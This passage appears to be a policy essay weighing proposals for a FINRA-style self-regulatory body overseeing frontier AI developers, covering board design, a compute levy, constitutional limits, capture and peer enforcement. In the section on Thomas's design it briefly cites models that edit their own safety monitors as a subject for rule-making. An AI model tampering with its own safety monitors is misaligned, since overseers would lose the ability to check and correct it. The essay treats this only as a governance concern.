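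The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises NERC. It can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject and can reject a poor one, but unlike the SEC, it cannot write its own version.

### From a law student's proposal to a stalled order

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. Under his plan, Congress would create a supervising agency, and the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry group, would become the self-regulatory organization (SRO). In June Google published a similar plan for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026).

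Google's version would begin with yearly audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks. Auditors would see "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents". Developers could respond to findings before the report was final, and only the new body would receive the report. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who sees only those documents could easily miss what the developer left out of them.

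Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made his own proposal in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", and that Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.

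Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, according to the version of the article in Claims Journal (2026). Developers had complained that the government's interventions, including the Fable 5 order, were unpredictable.

| Proposal | Supervisor | First duties | Funding |
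|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | A new agency | Follow binding rules, including tests before release | Fees from developers |
| Google, June | Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Follow a published framework and have a yearly audit | Industry |
| Hassabis, July | Federal government | Share models voluntarily | Mostly industry |
| Bessent, July | SEC | Not made public | Not made public |

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration drafted an executive order to create an SRO, but the effort stalled. In September the White House settled for the voluntary accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. There was still no AI SRO by early December.

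A stock exchange may be the first to regulate AI assurance this way, on a small scale. On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the SEC to approve standards that would require yearly independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards, with public reports (Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026)). Exchanges are self-regulatory organizations like FINRA, but a company that dislikes one exchange's rules can list on another, whereas a broker cannot choose a rival to FINRA.

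### Thomas's design

In July Thomas published a much more detailed plan, which dropped some of the April ideas. Any American company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. The supervising agency would update this threshold, because existing members would want to set it to their own advantage.

Thomas would build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models and keep it in the Commerce Department. The SEC has more experience overseeing SROs, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge cyber and biological threats.

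Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors, an arrangement that replaced Thomas's earlier idea of giving each company a seat. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

The supervisor could set a legal deadline for the SRO to write a rule on a particular subject, such as models that edit their own safety monitors. The SRO's technical staff would draft the rule, its board would vote on it, and the supervisor would approve it or send it back. If the SRO missed the deadline or produced an inadequate rule, the supervisor could impose its own. Companies would usually rather write the rule themselves, so this threat should make them act.

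Models would have to pass safety tests before any deployment, including internal deployment by the developer. Examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would also audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. If a developer disputed a finding, it and the SRO would first try to agree on a remedy. The developer could appeal a formal decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and suspensions mostly to the supervisor.

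Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified the version they were using. For models with published weights, the supervisor would keep a register of those that had passed its tests. Any company offering one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas accepts that determined individuals would still get hold of unapproved models, but the scheme would work better with businesses, which account for most use.

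All this needs a new law. Until then, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and that the government buy AI only from companies that follow its standards.

### A levy on computing power

The most practical argument for an SRO is pay. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. An SRO could pay that much without asking Congress for money each year.

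Thomas first proposed charging developers fees but now prefers a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set minimum and maximum rates. If the SRO employed 200 specialists at $1 million each and spent another $100 million on computing and other costs, its annual budget would be $300 million. A levy of 0.1% would cover that if customers spent $300 billion a year on computing power. If six developers instead paid equal fees, each would provide a sixth of the money and might expect some influence in return.

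The levy would reduce that influence less than it seems, because some developers also supply computing power. Google rents it to others, and Meta runs its own data centres. The law would have to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself, or Google and Meta could avoid much of the levy.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose letting industry pay for shared testing equipment but allowing only neutral sources to fund the work of defining "safe". They would also write funding and access to models into the same multiyear agreements, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. This arrangement would protect the standards better than a levy alone, but it needs a donor or government willing to pay for years.

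### Speed and distance from the president

An SRO can change its rules faster than Congress can pass a law. But the PCAOB is also a private body under the SEC, and one of its standards took more than six years. The legal deadlines in Thomas's plan therefore matter more than the choice of a private body.

Political independence is a stronger reason to prefer an SRO. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for cause. Thomas writes that after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A federal AI supervisor therefore could not be reliably independent, but an SRO's governors would not work for the president.

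This protection is limited because, in Thomas's plan, the supervisor approves the SRO's rules and budget and can veto new governors. A president who wanted weaker oversight could have the supervisor reject every strict rule without dismissing anybody. Thomas would require written reasons and let courts review disputes. These safeguards would help against an openly political decision, but court review might take longer than a model stays on the market.

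### How much power a private body can have

The US Constitution limits Congress's ability to give government power to private organisations. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate an industry if a public agency keeps final authority. The supervisor in Thomas's plan therefore approves every rule, hears appeals and can enforce the rules itself.

Horse racing shows how uncertain the boundary is. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power over racing safety and doping. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over the authority's rules, so Congress gave the commission power to change them. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while other appeals courts upheld the scheme. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider.

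In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI SRO might also be unable to bar a developer from the market on its own. It could still order tests or recommend a halt, but the supervisor would need staff ready to decide on a halt within days.

A Cato Institute commentary argues that fixing the constitutional problem could defeat the purpose of an SRO, because closer agency supervision of a private regulator adds approvals and delays. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" while stock exchanges governed themselves, but Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control in 1975.

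The commentary proposes several smaller bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One might test for cyber risks under the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. Only public officials could block a model or impose other serious penalties. This is a sensible division of powers, but a developer might have to satisfy several bodies for one model, and no existing agency is clearly suited to oversee loss-of-control risks. The commentary may also overstate how much closer supervision slows a regulator, since FINRA has changed its rules within months despite the closer supervision in place since 1975.

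Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises a more radical objection. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has argued in court that FINRA is itself unconstitutional, because people who enforce federal law must be appointed as the Constitution requires and be removable by the president. Judges may hesitate to accept an argument that would disrupt the regulation of every stockbroker. But the argument exposes a conflict in Thomas's plan, since the rule that protects governors from the president is also the one most open to this challenge.

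### Capture and barriers to new firms

In a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, Graham Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs but warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would at least make them argue in public. The board's independent majority is meant to stop the companies from controlling the result.

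That majority gives the independent governors limited control. On a board with eight independent governors and five from industry, a majority is seven, so the industry governors need only two independent votes. Thomas would also require every new independent governor to win a majority of the industry governors as well as of the sitting independents. Three of the five industry governors could therefore reject anyone with a reputation for strictness. Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, where public governors' own conflicts of interest can gradually change the board's priorities. A better rule would let the industry object to a candidate's competence or conflicts of interest but not block the appointment.

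The SRO could also favour its members over newcomers. Thomas thinks this risk is small because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, far more than complying with the rules. This is a good argument about cost, but it doesn't address delay. A new company that waits two months for approval may run out of money, while an established one can support itself by selling its older models. Thomas does deny the SRO authority over the rules on published weights, which stops members from writing rules for some of their cheapest competitors.

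### Whether so few companies can police one another

FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI SRO might have only about a dozen. Thomas argues that a small membership makes oversight easier, because another Madoff could not go unnoticed among so few firms. But Madoff was one of the best-known people in his industry, and he hid the fraud in a part of his business that FINRA did not examine. The equivalent for AI developers is their internal use of AI, so the SRO's power to inspect that use matters more than the number of members.

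Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. A company that already tests its models thoroughly would gain if the SRO forced a careless competitor to do the same. But in a small group, each company knows that if it reports a rival, the rival may later report it. All of them would save money if the SRO interpreted a demanding rule loosely. Competing for the same customers every day did not stop Nasdaq's dealers from keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices.

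The nuclear industry is a more hopeful comparison. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident could have shut them all down. Legal scholars call an industry with this kind of shared risk a "community of fate", and *Wall Street as Community of Fate* proposes similar self-regulation to prevent financial crises. AI developers also have a reason to prevent one another's disasters, since the public would probably blame the whole industry. But AI developers lose customers to one another when they slow down, whereas nuclear operators mostly sold power in separate regions.

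Even the nuclear institute needed a strong public regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made major changes only after the government shut the plant in 1987 over operators sleeping on duty.

Antitrust law is another difficulty. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the main legal limit on self-regulation, because rivals who agree to delay products may be violating it. Thomas would have Congress exempt cooperation on safety. The exemption should cover only agreements that the supervisor has approved, because developers could otherwise use safety meetings to coordinate prices and launch dates.

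An AI SRO would also struggle to use its heaviest penalty, expulsion. When FINRA expels one of its 3,000 brokerage firms, customers can move to another. Barring one of a dozen AI developers could disrupt millions of users and send its business to competitors whose representatives sit on the SRO's board. Suspending a single model would be a more credible threat, especially if the supervisor made the decision. The supervisor would then need its own testers to know when the SRO was being too lenient, so an industry-funded SRO would still need a well-staffed public agency above it.
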